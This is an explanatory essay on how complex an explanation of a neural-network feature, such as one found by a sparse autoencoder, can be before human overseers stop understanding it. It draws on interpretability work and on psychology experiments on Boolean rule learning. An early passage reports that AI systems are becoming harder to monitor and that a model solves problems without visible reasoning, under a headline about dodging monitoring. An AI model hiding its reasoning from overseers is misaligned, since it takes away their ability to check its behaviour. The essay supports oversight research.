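# How complex an explanation of a neural-network feature can be before people stop understanding it

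## What is a feature explanation, and what must an overseer be able to do with it?

A feature explanation is a description, in words or in logic, of the inputs that make one internal part of an AI model active. Examples are "terms from mathematics" and "words that start with S, except 'short'". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models, now produce thousands of these descriptions, mostly with the help of other AI models. They hope the descriptions can show an overseer, a person who relies on explanations to judge whether a model is behaving acceptably, things that the model's outputs do not. This works only if the overseer can understand the description, and an accurate description can be long and complicated. Finding out how complicated it can be before people stop understanding it involves studying people as well as neural networks.

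Overseers increasingly need to see inside AI systems. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes.

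### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers before it. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer has a list of numbers called its activity. The obvious way to find out what a model represents is to pick one neuron and look at the text that makes its number high.

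Explaining neurons one at a time mostly goes badly, because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, which means that one neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the usual account, which is that the model encodes more things than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activity. A feature is such a direction, or a single unit, whose activity researchers take to represent something about the input. An explanation of a feature states a hypothesis about what it represents.

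To pull the directions apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a model that sorts news articles by topic. At the layer they chose, the model's activity on each token is a list of 768 numbers. Their SAE has 6,144 features and may use only 8 of them at a time to rebuild those 768 numbers. In the common version, where x is the model's activity and f the list of feature values, the two steps are:

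f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line (the encoder) computes how active each feature is, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second (the decoder) adds up the directions of the active features to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ closer to x while penalising activity in f, or capping it, as Kerrigan and colleagues did. Training doesn't specify what the features should represent, so they have no labels. One feature in the news model turned out to be active on sports statistics.

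The large-scale analysis in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons. Some SAE features still activate on several distinct concepts, though, and others show no clear pattern.

### How a pipeline writes an explanation

A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers usually inspect about a hundred by hand, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Language models therefore write the explanations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, proposed this method for neurons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* lists its three steps. First, GPT-4 is given text marked with a neuron's activity and writes an explanation. GPT-4 then uses the explanation to simulate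 how active the neuron would be on a piece of text. Finally, the explanation is scored by how well the simulated activity matches the real activity.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Better explainers helped, but they can't remove the limit that comes from OpenAI's request for short explanations. OpenAI noted that a neuron's behaviour may be "impossible to describe succinctly" because it mixes many concepts or tracks one that people have no word for.

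The pipeline for SAE features follows the same plan. The explainer knows nothing about a feature beyond the examples it is given. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave it up to ten of the inputs on which the feature was most active, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. With only the strongest examples, the explainer could have described the peak of the feature's activity and missed the rest. A different language model then predicted whether the feature was active in a text excerpt, using only the description and the excerpt. Liu and Deng (2026) observe in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that descriptions made this way are still often broad summaries of whatever the examples have in common. The scores also have weaknesses. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules that don't use the explanation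 at all can beat the model scorers.

### An explanation is a rule

The scoring step treats the explanation as a classification rule that should predict, for any input, whether the feature is active. Real features also vary in strength, which a yes-or-no rule ignores. What psychologists know about how people learn and apply rules may therefore bear on feature explanations, though this connection is an inference.

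*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines feature 6510 of an SAE trained on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. The feature appears to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on the word "short". Another feature, number 1085, activates instead. Representing "short" with separate features would take two, "starts with S" and "short". Training penalizes the SAE for each active feature, so the SAE learns to include the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

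Leaving other exceptions aside for a moment, here is the explanation of feature 6510 in three forms.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Phrase | Words that start with S, except "short" |
| Formula | starts with S ∧ ¬"short" |
| List of cases | "sail" ∨ "salt" ∨ "sand" ∨ … and so on through every S-word but "short" |

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or", which in logic allows both sides to be true. A literal is one mention of a simple property or its negation, so the formula has two literals. A disjunct is one of the alternatives joined by "or", so the list has one disjunct for each word. The explanation of a polysemantic feature has disjuncts that are unrelated to each other. If a single feature were active on both mathematical terms and misspelt words, for example, its explanation would have to join the two with "or".

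The exclusive or of A and B is true when exactly one of them holds. Written with "and", "or" and "not", it takes four literals, (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B). Feature 6510 also fits this pattern, since it is active when a word starts with S or is "short", but not both. No word can be "short" without starting with S, so the second disjunct never applies, and removing it leaves the two-literal formula again. Because formulas of different lengths can describe the same behaviour, the usual measure, Boolean complexity, counts the literals in the shortest one. Psychologists have tested this measure as a predictor of how hard a concept is to learn.

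Description length is a more general measure: it is the number of symbols or bits needed to state something in a given language. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 words, 1,000 of which start with S, and a feature responds to all but one of those 1,000. Identifying one word takes 16 bits, so listing the 999 words takes 15,984 bits. If the language also has a term for "starts with S" that takes about 16 bits, the formula "starts with S and is not this one word" takes about 32 bits, plus a few for the connectives. Without that term, only the list is available, so description length depends on the vocabulary as much as on the feature.

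Chanin and colleagues measured how well feature 6510 agrees with "starts with S" and got an F1 score of 0.81. F1 equals 2H / (2H + E), where H is the number of tokens that fit the rule and activate the feature, and E is the number that do only one of these. A score of 0.81 therefore means about 47 exceptions for every 100 tokens that do both, and "short" accounts for very few of those exceptions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that is active on all but an arbitrary 5% of the tokens it should be active on. In the imaginary dictionary, that makes 50 exceptions. If they have nothing in common, the accurate formula has 51 literals, while a person would want to read an explanation with only one.

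### Four tests of understanding

People often say they understand an explanation when they have only found it easy to read. A safer definition of understanding for oversight is based on what a reader can do with the explanation, and four abilities are worth testing.

To classify new inputs, the reader uses the explanation to predict whether the feature will be active on text they haven't seen before. The automated pipelines test their scoring models on the same task. Explainable AI researchers call how well a reader can predict a system's behaviour from an explanation "simulatability".

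One test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to write text that activates the feature. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, includes a similar automated test called "clarity". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a version in which a language model writes texts from the description, and the score measures whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. Kerrigan and colleagues gave human users a box for typing their own text, and five PhD students tried the tool. One problem was that a snippet copied from the feature's own examples could produce different activity in the box, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original activity. If an explanation leaves out such context, its reader will have trouble writing text that activates the feature.

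An overseer must also be able to name near misses, which are inputs that closely resemble those that activate the feature but do not activate it. For feature 6510, "short" is a near miss. An overseer who can name near misses knows where the rule stops, which activating examples alone cannot teach because they all fall within the rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a machine version of this task. Besides random inactive texts, the scorer received up to 50 harder ones per feature, on which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active.

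**Noticing that the explanation is wrong** is the fourth test, and the first in which the reader has to check the explanation instead of relying on it. The reader compares it with examples of the feature's activity and says where it fails. Kim and colleagues built their DECODE system to help experts do this, and they sort the failures by source. The explanation may miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word-ending, or a shared context, such as topic or tone. The problem may instead lie in the feature, because it is active on unrelated inputs or because two features split one concept arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues want people to do this checking because language models both write and grade the explanations in the standard pipeline, so their errors can go undetected.

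The fourth test probably matters most for safety, and an explanation that reads well may make it harder to pass. Chanin and colleagues write that feature 6510's failure to activate on "short" leads to "a false sense of understanding". Nothing in the phrase "starts with S" would prompt a reader to look for this exception.

### Comprehensible and faithful

A reader who is given the explanation "starts with S" might say that the feature is active on the word "short". That answer follows from the explanation, but it is wrong because the feature is not active on that word. Answers in any of the first three tests can therefore be scored against either the explanation or the feature. Scoring them against the explanation measures whether it is comprehensible, meaning that a person can apply it. Comparing the explanation itself with the feature measures whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches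 when the feature is active.

Comprehensible but unfaithful explanations are easy to find, even for features that seem well understood. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model doesn't seem to explain these results. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

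Six percent may be less tolerable than it sounds. Tian and colleagues had first set aside nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, because those features were too rarely active or stopped activating when the surrounding text was cut, and they warn that this may favour simpler features. How much an error matters also depends on the feature. An overseer who reads "harmful requests" on a label will expect the feature to be active on every harmful request, and may take inactivity as a sign that all is well.

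An explanation can be faithful even though nobody can comprehend it. One example is the complete list of words that activate feature 6510. A purer example is the SAE's own arithmetic. In a ReLU SAE with 768 inputs, 768 weights and one constant determine exactly when a feature is active, given the model's activity. A person who reads those 769 numbers will fail all four tests.

*FADE* uses "faithfulness" in a second sense, to mean a feature's causal role in what the model goes on to write, as distinct from when the feature is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" is faithful in the first sense either way, and an overseer could pass all four tests with it and still not know which of the two the neuron does.

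## How does difficulty grow with the length of a rule?

Adding exceptions and alternatives can usually make an explanation more faithful, but it also makes the explanation longer. Since the 1960s, psychologists have been measuring how much harder longer rules are for people. Their experiments used amoebas, flasks and coloured shapes instead of neural-network features, and in most of them people had to work out the rule from labelled examples. An overseer is given the rule in words, so applying these results to feature explanations is an inference.

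### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the benchmark experiment in 1961. It can be described with eight objects, each black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. The experimenter puts four of them into a category and leaves out the other four. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but only six distinct logical structures, because many choices differ only in which property fills which role. For example, "black objects" has the same structure as "squares" or "small objects".

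| Type | Example of a category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | Easiest |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | Second easiest |
| III | Large black objects and small squares | Harder, level with IV and V |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties black, square and large | Harder, level with III and V |
| V | Black objects except the large black square, plus the large white square | Harder, level with III and IV |
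| VI | Objects with exactly one, or all three, of the properties black, square and large | Hardest |

*The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a 2013 review by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, describes the experiments. In the first, people saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged, and gradually learned the category. In two others, they saw all the objects with their labels at once, and had to remember the category and write a rule for it. The order of difficulty was the same with both methods. This is surprising because people can ignore the logic and memorise the four members. If everyone did that, all six types would be equally hard.

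### Feldman's law

Nobody had a simple explanation of this order for almost forty years, until Jacob Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a category's difficulty is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the number of literals in its shortest formula. By Feldman's count, the six types have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches the order of difficulty people show.

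Six numbers can fit a pattern by chance, so Feldman extended the test to every type of category that has two, three or four members and uses three or four properties. These 41 types fall into six families, each with a fixed number of properties and members. The Shepard types are one of these families.

The objects in this experiment were amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. The 215 participants saw every possible amoeba on one screen, with members of a new "species" in the top half and the others in the bottom half. They had 10 to 20 seconds to study it, with more time for categories with more members. The same amoebas then appeared one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species. In the Shepard family, the two groups are the same size. Outside that family, Feldman ran each type in two versions, one with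 the smaller group as the species and one with the larger. This gave 76 categories in all.

Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Feldman plotted the logarithm of the proportion of correct answers against the number of literals, so a straight line on these graphs means that each extra literal multiplies accuracy by the same factor. The line must eventually level off, since a participant who guesses still gets about half the answers right. The experiment also tested only short formulas. With at most four members and four properties, even a plain list of the members has at most 16 literals. The accurate formula for the imaginary "starts with S" feature with 50 unrelated exceptions has 51, and we can't tell from Feldman's data how people would do with that.

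When Feldman averaged over the two versions, length accounted for between 37% and 98% of the variance in accuracy within single families. Across all 76 categories, length and version together accounted for 50%.

### Counting literals by hand

The measure is easy to try on paper. Let A stand for black, B for square and C for large. The formula for any rule can start as a list of the rule's members, with one literal per property for each member, and then be shortened where possible.

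With two properties, "A and B" has a single member, the black square. Its formula is A ∧ B, with two literals.

"A or B" has three members, so the list has six literals:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

This shrinks to A ∨ B, again with two literals.

"A exclusive-or B" takes four literals when written as a list of its cases, and factoring can't shorten it because the two disjuncts, A ∧ ¬B and ¬A ∧ B, share no literal. The Type II category in the table, black squares and white triangles, is the same rule with one property negated.

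The three-feature version, called parity, covers objects with an odd number of the properties A, B and C. This is Type VI. The list of its four members has 12 literals:

(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C)

The first two members share A and the last two share ¬A, so each can be written once:

(A ∧ ((B ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C))) ∨ (¬A ∧ ((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C)))

The description of the parity category can be shortened only from 12 literals to 10, while the description of "black objects" can be shortened from 12 to one. In Feldman's account, people learn a category by compressing its description, so "black objects" is easy to learn and parity is hard.

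Length can't explain why "and" was easier to learn than "or" in the early studies that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, because "A and B" and "A or B" both have two literals. Feldman's answer was that both rules divide the objects one against three and differ only in which group is named, the single object for "A and B" or the three for "A or B". Throughout the experiment, people did better when the smaller group was the named species, whatever the length of the formula.

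Goodwin and Johnson-Laird estimate that this second effect explains almost 20% of the variance in Feldman's data. Because Feldman varied it independently of length, length itself explains only roughly 30%, a good deal less than one would expect of a "law". The second effect may make feature explanations slightly easier to understand, since an SAE feature is active on only a few inputs and the inputs its explanation describes are therefore nearly always the smaller group.

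### Shorter formulas than Feldman's

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used rules of thumb such as factoring, which missed some shorter formulas. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a more systematic procedure to the six Shepard types and got notably different complexity values for some of them.

The problem is that Feldman's formulas for Types III and IV are longer than necessary. For the example in the table, his Type IV formula is "black and not a small triangle, or white, square and large", which has six literals. The word "white" is unnecessary because a large black square already qualifies, so five literals are enough. His Type III formula is "black and not a small triangle, or white, square and small", which also has six literals, but "large and black, or small and square" describes the same objects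 with four.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the corrected counts for Types I to VI as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. These no longer match how hard people find each type. They make Type III as easy as Type II, and they separate Types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard. Vigo concluded that the corrected values fail to predict the order of difficulty. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that true minimal descriptions also do much worse on Feldman's full data, which extends beyond these six types.

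So the wrong formulas predict difficulty better than the right ones, possibly because people think in something closer to the wrong ones. Feldman's versions of Types III, IV and V all describe the category as the black objects, minus one exception, plus one white object. A learner who starts with a simple rule and then patches it would find these three types about equally hard. RULEX, a computer model of category learning, works in roughly this way, by combining rules with stored exceptions, and it reproduces the Shepard order.

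People's descriptions of categories also suggest that they seldom find the shortest formula. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, three switches controlled a light, and participants learned which settings turned it on and then described them. Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas. Most were lists of alternatives joined by "or". Others used concepts outside Boolean logic, such as switches being "in the same position" or the number of switches pointing to the right.

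Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour a different measure, the number of possibilities that remain after a person drops the properties that make no difference. This is close to counting disjuncts instead of literals. It accounts for 57% of the variance in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for a later measure of Feldman's and 42% for one of Vigo's. These gaps are modest, and all the measures leave much of the variance unexplained.

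Formula length gives a rough ranking of difficulty, with longer formulas mostly belonging to harder categories. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) tested Feldman's counts on newer data from a second laboratory, Vigo's, where participants learned to classify pictures of flasks. Within each family of categories, the rank correlation between the counts and the observed difficulty was between 0.79 and 1. However, some families contain only three types, which makes a perfect correlation easy to get, and the counts came from Feldman's catalogue rather than from the corrected formulas.

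### Exceptions, guesses and properties with many values

Boolean complexity has no room for a rule that is nearly right. Either a formula picks out exactly the members or it doesn't count. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, moved to a more forgiving principle called minimum description length. In its usual form, the learner looks for the smallest total of two costs:

total bits = bits to state the rule + bits to state what the rule gets wrong

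Fass and Feldman tested people on a wide range of two-dimensional categories, from simple to highly irregular, and found that the minimum description length principle accounted well for how well people learned them.

An explanation that takes few bits in total may still be hard for an overseer to read. In the imaginary dictionary, "starts with S" with its 50 exceptions takes about 816 bits, while a list of the 950 words that activate the feature takes 15,200. The rule is much shorter than the list, but a person still has to read the 50 exceptions.

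Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) recast rule learning in terms of probability. A Bayesian learner weighs each candidate rule by how probable it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

Longer rules start with a lower probability. If a rule that takes L bits starts with a probability proportional to 2^−L, choosing the most probable rule is nearly the same as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description.

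The Bayesian version is more useful for thinking about mistakes, because it describes learning in terms of odds. In a made-up case, one rule is three bits longer than another, so the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of the short one. The learner also allows that one label in ten may be wrong, so each counterexample to the short rule shifts the odds by a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). After one counterexample the odds are 8 to 9, almost even, and after two they are 8 to 81 against the short rule. A learner like this gives up the short rule quickly, but only after meeting cases where it fails. Someone studying feature 6510, the "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short", could look at many S-words without meeting that case. If people reason about features this way, they will hold on to short explanations longest when exceptions are rare.

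Real text has another complication, which is that many of its properties have more than two values. A passage may be in English, Chinese or Arabic, and "not English" doesn't tell you which of the others it is. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, point out that Boolean complexity doesn't extend easily to such properties. They used Feldman's later measure, algebraic complexity, which breaks a category down into regularities of the form "if it is red, then it is not a square". A regularity with K conditions before the "then" has K + 1 literals. If λ_K is the number of regularities with K conditions, the complexity is

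C = Σ (K + 1) λ_K

or, in words, the total number of literals in all the regularities.

Fourteen students each learned 54 categories of objects that came in three colours and three shapes. Their performance got worse as C rose, and the trend was statistically reliable. But C accounted for only 6% of the variance in performance on one set of categories and 11% on the other.

Those figures are much lower than Feldman's 50%, but the two aren't quite comparable. Judging by the regressions' sample sizes, Aitkin and Feldman treated each person's score on each kind of category as a separate data point, while Feldman's 50% was for scores averaged over people, which removes most of the differences between individuals. The low figures are arguably more relevant here, because an overseer is one person reading one explanation. If the same holds for feature explanations, their length will be a poor guide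 to whether that person understands them.

### The order is not fixed

In Type II, the members are black squares and white triangles. No single property helps identify them, because half the objects of each color and half the objects of each shape are members. Yet in the classic result, Type II is the second easiest to learn, ahead of "at least two of the three", where every property is a useful clue.

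Pape and colleagues report that Kurtz and others, in a 2013 literature review and series of new experiments, found this advantage to be fragile. Participants told to look for rules were likely to show it, while those given neutral instructions were not. Type II scores also split into two groups, with some people learning it very fast and others quite slowly, so an average describes neither group well.

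Crump and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern when they ran the Shepard task online with paid workers, in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*. At first many participants never mastered anything beyond Type I, and higher pay made no real difference to how well they learned. Some believed that the rule changed during the experiment. When participants had to answer questions about the instructions before starting, the results came closer to those from the laboratory, though errors on Type II still fell at about the same rate as on Type IV. Two perfect blocks of 16 trials were reached by 100% of participants for Type I, 73.1% for Type II, 56.4% for Type IV and 44.8% for Type VI.

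More than four in ten participants did not master "at least two of black, square and large", a five-literal rule about three visible properties. They had to discover the rule, which an overseer doesn't, but that is still a high failure rate for such a small rule.

The order of difficulty also changes with the objects being classified. In *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) gave 288 people the same six types, but with properties that are hard to see separately. Brightness, hue and saturation are the standard example, because people see them together as one colour. Type II was now harder than Types III, IV and V. Pape and colleagues list similar results for children and rhesus monkeys. In *Pastry phonotactics*, Moreton and Pertsova found Type II harder than Types III and IV, both with speech sounds and with visual versions of the same patterns.

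Pape and colleagues have a neat explanation, which replaces formula length with uncertainty. Ask how many bits of uncertainty about membership remain when a person knows none, one, two or all three of an object's properties, and add up the four answers. For Type II:

- With no properties known, 1 bit remains, because half the objects are members.
- With one property known, 1 bit still remains.
- With two known, nothing remains if they are colour and shape, but 1 bit remains if one of them is size.
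- With all three known, nothing remains.

For Type II, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for a person who can pick out the two properties that matter. For a person who can't, the third term is the average over the three pairs, 0.67, so the total is 2.67. The total for Type IV is 2.31 either way because its three properties are interchangeable. Type II should therefore be easier than Type IV for someone who can choose what to attend to, and harder for someone who can't. The "best choice" totals accounted for 83% of the variance in error rates in an earlier laboratory replication of the classic task, and the average-based totals accounted for 97% in Nosofsky and Palmeri's experiment, though each comparison uses only six data points.

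If this is right, an explanation in words may help readers just by naming the properties that matter. It would help less where readers can't judge those properties separately in a text. For example, "sarcastic but not hostile" is a two-literal rule, but it isn't much use to a reader who can't tell sarcasm from hostility.

### Length depends on the language

Every count so far assumes formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". Nothing in logic requires that choice. "Not both", which logicians call NAND, is enough on its own to express every Boolean category, and so is the pair "or" and "not". A language could also have a single symbol for exclusive-or. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, list the shortest formulas for the same categories in three such languages. Counting the literals in them gives this:

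| Operators in the language | "A and B" | "A or B" | "A exclusive-or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND only | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| And, or, not, nor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Or, not, exclusive-or | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last language, exclusive-or is not longer than "and". If we also count operators, "and" becomes longer than "or", although people find "or" harder. This is because the language has no symbol for "and", so we have to write "A and B" as ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B).

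Length also stops predicting the Shepard order if the language has a symbol for exclusive-or. Parity over three properties, the type people find hardest, can then be written as A, B and C joined by two of these symbols, which takes three literals. That makes it shorter than Type III, which people find moderately hard and which still takes four. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to leave exclusive-or out of the language, and report that the predictions get much worse when it is included.

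The differences between languages grow with the number of properties. Four properties make 16 objects, and each object can be in or out of a category, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 categories. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, report that a language with nine operators can express every category in at most eight symbols. Some categories take 16 symbols with NAND alone, and some take 35 with "or" and "not". These numbers seem to depend on the method of counting, because Carcassi and Szymanik put the maximum for NAND at 26.

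A well-known theorem limits how much the length of a description can depend on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same object differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object is. That amount hardly matters for a description of a million bits, but it can be larger than the explanation itself when the explanation is only ten words long.

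Carcassi and Szymanik also trained small neural networks on all 65,536 categories and compared how hard each one was to learn with the length of its formula in each of 358 languages. In every language, categories with longer formulas tended to be harder to learn, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. The learning results were the same in every comparison, so this variation came only from the language used to measure length.

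It would help to know which logical language people think in, and experiments might reveal it, since each language makes different categories easy to learn. In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) tested whether this could work in principle by simulating learners with a known language and trying to identify it from their answers alone.

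According to the 2023 paper's summary, the vast majority of the languages can in principle be recovered accurately, though this depends crucially on the design of the experiment. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, however, write that recovery succeeded in "well under one percent" of the simulated experiments. Szymanik is an author of both papers. The first statement may refer to languages that some good design could identify, and the second to individual simulated experiments.

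Szymanik's slides, *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, report two sets of simulated experiments. The first set, of 25,776 experiments, varied the number of participants from 1 to 250, the number of examples they saw, and how strongly they preferred short formulas. Languages were easier to identify when there were more participants, when the preference for short formulas was stronger, and when the language had fewer operators. In the second set, learners judged all 16 objects one after another and got feedback each time, and a strong preference for short formulas was enough to identify most of the languages.

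People are a harder case than these simulated learners, which always favoured the shortest formula in their language. The switch experiment showed that people often settle for longer ones. In another experiment, results from human participants on 108 concepts supported a rich set of operators over a minimal one, which narrows the choice of operators but doesn't settle it. For now, anyone who proposes a limit on the number of literals in a feature explanation also has to say which words count as a literal.

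## Which logical forms do people learn reliably, and where do they fail?

Feldman's law covers rules about an object's own properties, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Everyday explanations also use phrases such as "the only", "the largest" and "the same as", which compare a thing with others around it. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) tested both kinds of rule in an online experiment with 108 concepts and 1,596 participants. Here too, participants had to discover each rule from examples, so applying the results to feature explanations is again an inference.

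### The meaning of "wudsy"

Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word from an alien language. They saw random sets of one to five objects, drawn from 27 circles, triangles and rectangles in three colours and three sizes. They marked the objects in each set that they thought were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. After a mistake, they had to wait five seconds. Each concept took 25 sets, or about 75 judgements. Participants were warned that whether an object was wudsy might depend on the rest of its set.

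In a made-up example, a small green triangle in the first set was wudsy and a large blue circle wasn't. In the second set, neither a small yellow rectangle nor a small blue circle was wudsy. The third set has five objects, including a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The answers so far fit "triangles", "green objects" and "smaller than a blue object". Many people would choose "triangles" and mark both triangles as wudsy. The answers to the third set will eliminate some of these rules.

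Average accuracy was 78%, against 56% for someone who guesses at random but answers "wudsy" as often as the rule is true. If a rule is true of a fraction p of the objects, this guesser is right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is never less than half.

Piantadosi and colleagues sorted the 108 concepts by average accuracy and split the list into thirds. Thirty-four of the concepts are Boolean, and the other 74 are relational, meaning they depend on how an object relates to the others in its set.

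| Third | Boolean concepts | Relational concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 25, such as "circle and blue", "not circle" and "circle or blue" | 12, such as "the only circle" and "one of the smallest" |
| Middle | 9, such as "neither circle nor blue" and "circle exclusive-or blue" | 27, such as "the only blue object" and "same shape as a blue object" |
| Hardest | None | 35, such as "same size as a circle" and "exactly one object is blue" |

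*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that in the last quarter of the judgements, when people had seen most of the evidence, accuracy was 93% for Boolean rules and 79% for relational ones. So most people can learn a short Boolean rule about visible properties if they get immediate feedback and can look back at every earlier answer, but they learn relational rules much less reliably.

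### Why "or" is harder than "and"

The next table shows where some of the Boolean rules rank in the full list of concepts, where 1 is the concept with the highest accuracy. A cell has two numbers when the experiment included the same rule twice, under different formulas. For example, "circle or blue" also appeared as "if it is not blue, it is a circle". The percentages assume that all 27 objects appear equally often.

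| Rule | Place out of 108 | Objects that fit | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and not blue | 7 and 18 | 22% | 65% |
| Not circle | 9 | 67% | 56% |
| Circle and blue | 15 | 11% | 80% |
| Blue or green | 16 | 67% | 56% |
| Circle or blue | 25 and 32 | 56% | 51% |
| Not both circle and blue | 28 | 89% | 80% |
| Neither circle nor blue | 48 | 44% | 51% |
| Circle exclusive-or blue | 62 | 44% | 51% |
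| Both circle and blue, or neither | 70 and 71 | 56% | 51% |

Identical rules ended up as many as 11 places apart, so small differences in this table mean little.

Participants score higher on "circle and blue" than on "circle or blue", but the comparison isn't fair because someone who always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time on the first rule and 44% on the second. Piantadosi and colleagues add that even an ideal learner with no preference between the two might find "and" easier, because it is true less often and each object that fits the rule therefore gives more information.

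Older experiments found the same asymmetry. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin noted that intelligent adults, who normally choose efficient strategies for finding an "and" rule, become inefficient and confused when the rule is an "or". They typically keep using the strategies that work for "and".

Those strategies fail because members of an "or" category may not share any of the properties that define it. Every member of "circle and blue" is a blue circle, so a person can compare two members and keep whatever they have in common. But a green circle and a blue triangle both belong to "circle or blue" and share neither colour nor shape, so someone who compares them will discard both of the properties that matter. Non-members are more useful here because every one of them lacks both properties, but people seem to make less use of them. When Piantadosi and colleagues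 fitted models of learning to people's answers, the best fit came from assuming that people remember members better than non-members, even though both stayed on the screen.

To learn an "or" rule, people must work out which properties matter and how they combine. *Attribute- and Rule-Learning Aspects of Conceptual Behavior* (Haygood and Bourne, 1965) tested these two tasks separately and together. The wudsy participants had to do both. A written explanation tells the reader both the properties and how they combine, which should remove much of the difficulty with "or".

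The same difficulty may arise when an overseer checks an explanation against examples of the feature's activity. Suppose a polysemantic feature is active on mathematical terms and on misspelt words, but its explanation mentions only the mathematical terms. An overseer who looks for what the examples have in common may dismiss the misspelt words as noise. This is a guess based on the experiments with shapes, and no one has tested it with feature explanations.

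### When the alternatives belong together

"Blue or green" is about as easy as "circle and blue", and Piantadosi and colleagues note that it is easier than "circle or blue". Blue and green are both colours, so a person can attend to colour and ignore everything else. Chance accuracy is only about five points higher for "blue or green" than for "circle or blue", so this comparison is much fairer than the one between "and" and "or". "Circle or triangle", which uses only shape, ranked 12th, while "smallest size or blue", which mixes size and colour, ranked 50th.

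The experiment had only three colours, however, so "blue or green" means the same as "not yellow". People may have learned the one-literal version. The size rules suggest that there is more to it:

- "Small or medium", the same as "not large", came 11th.
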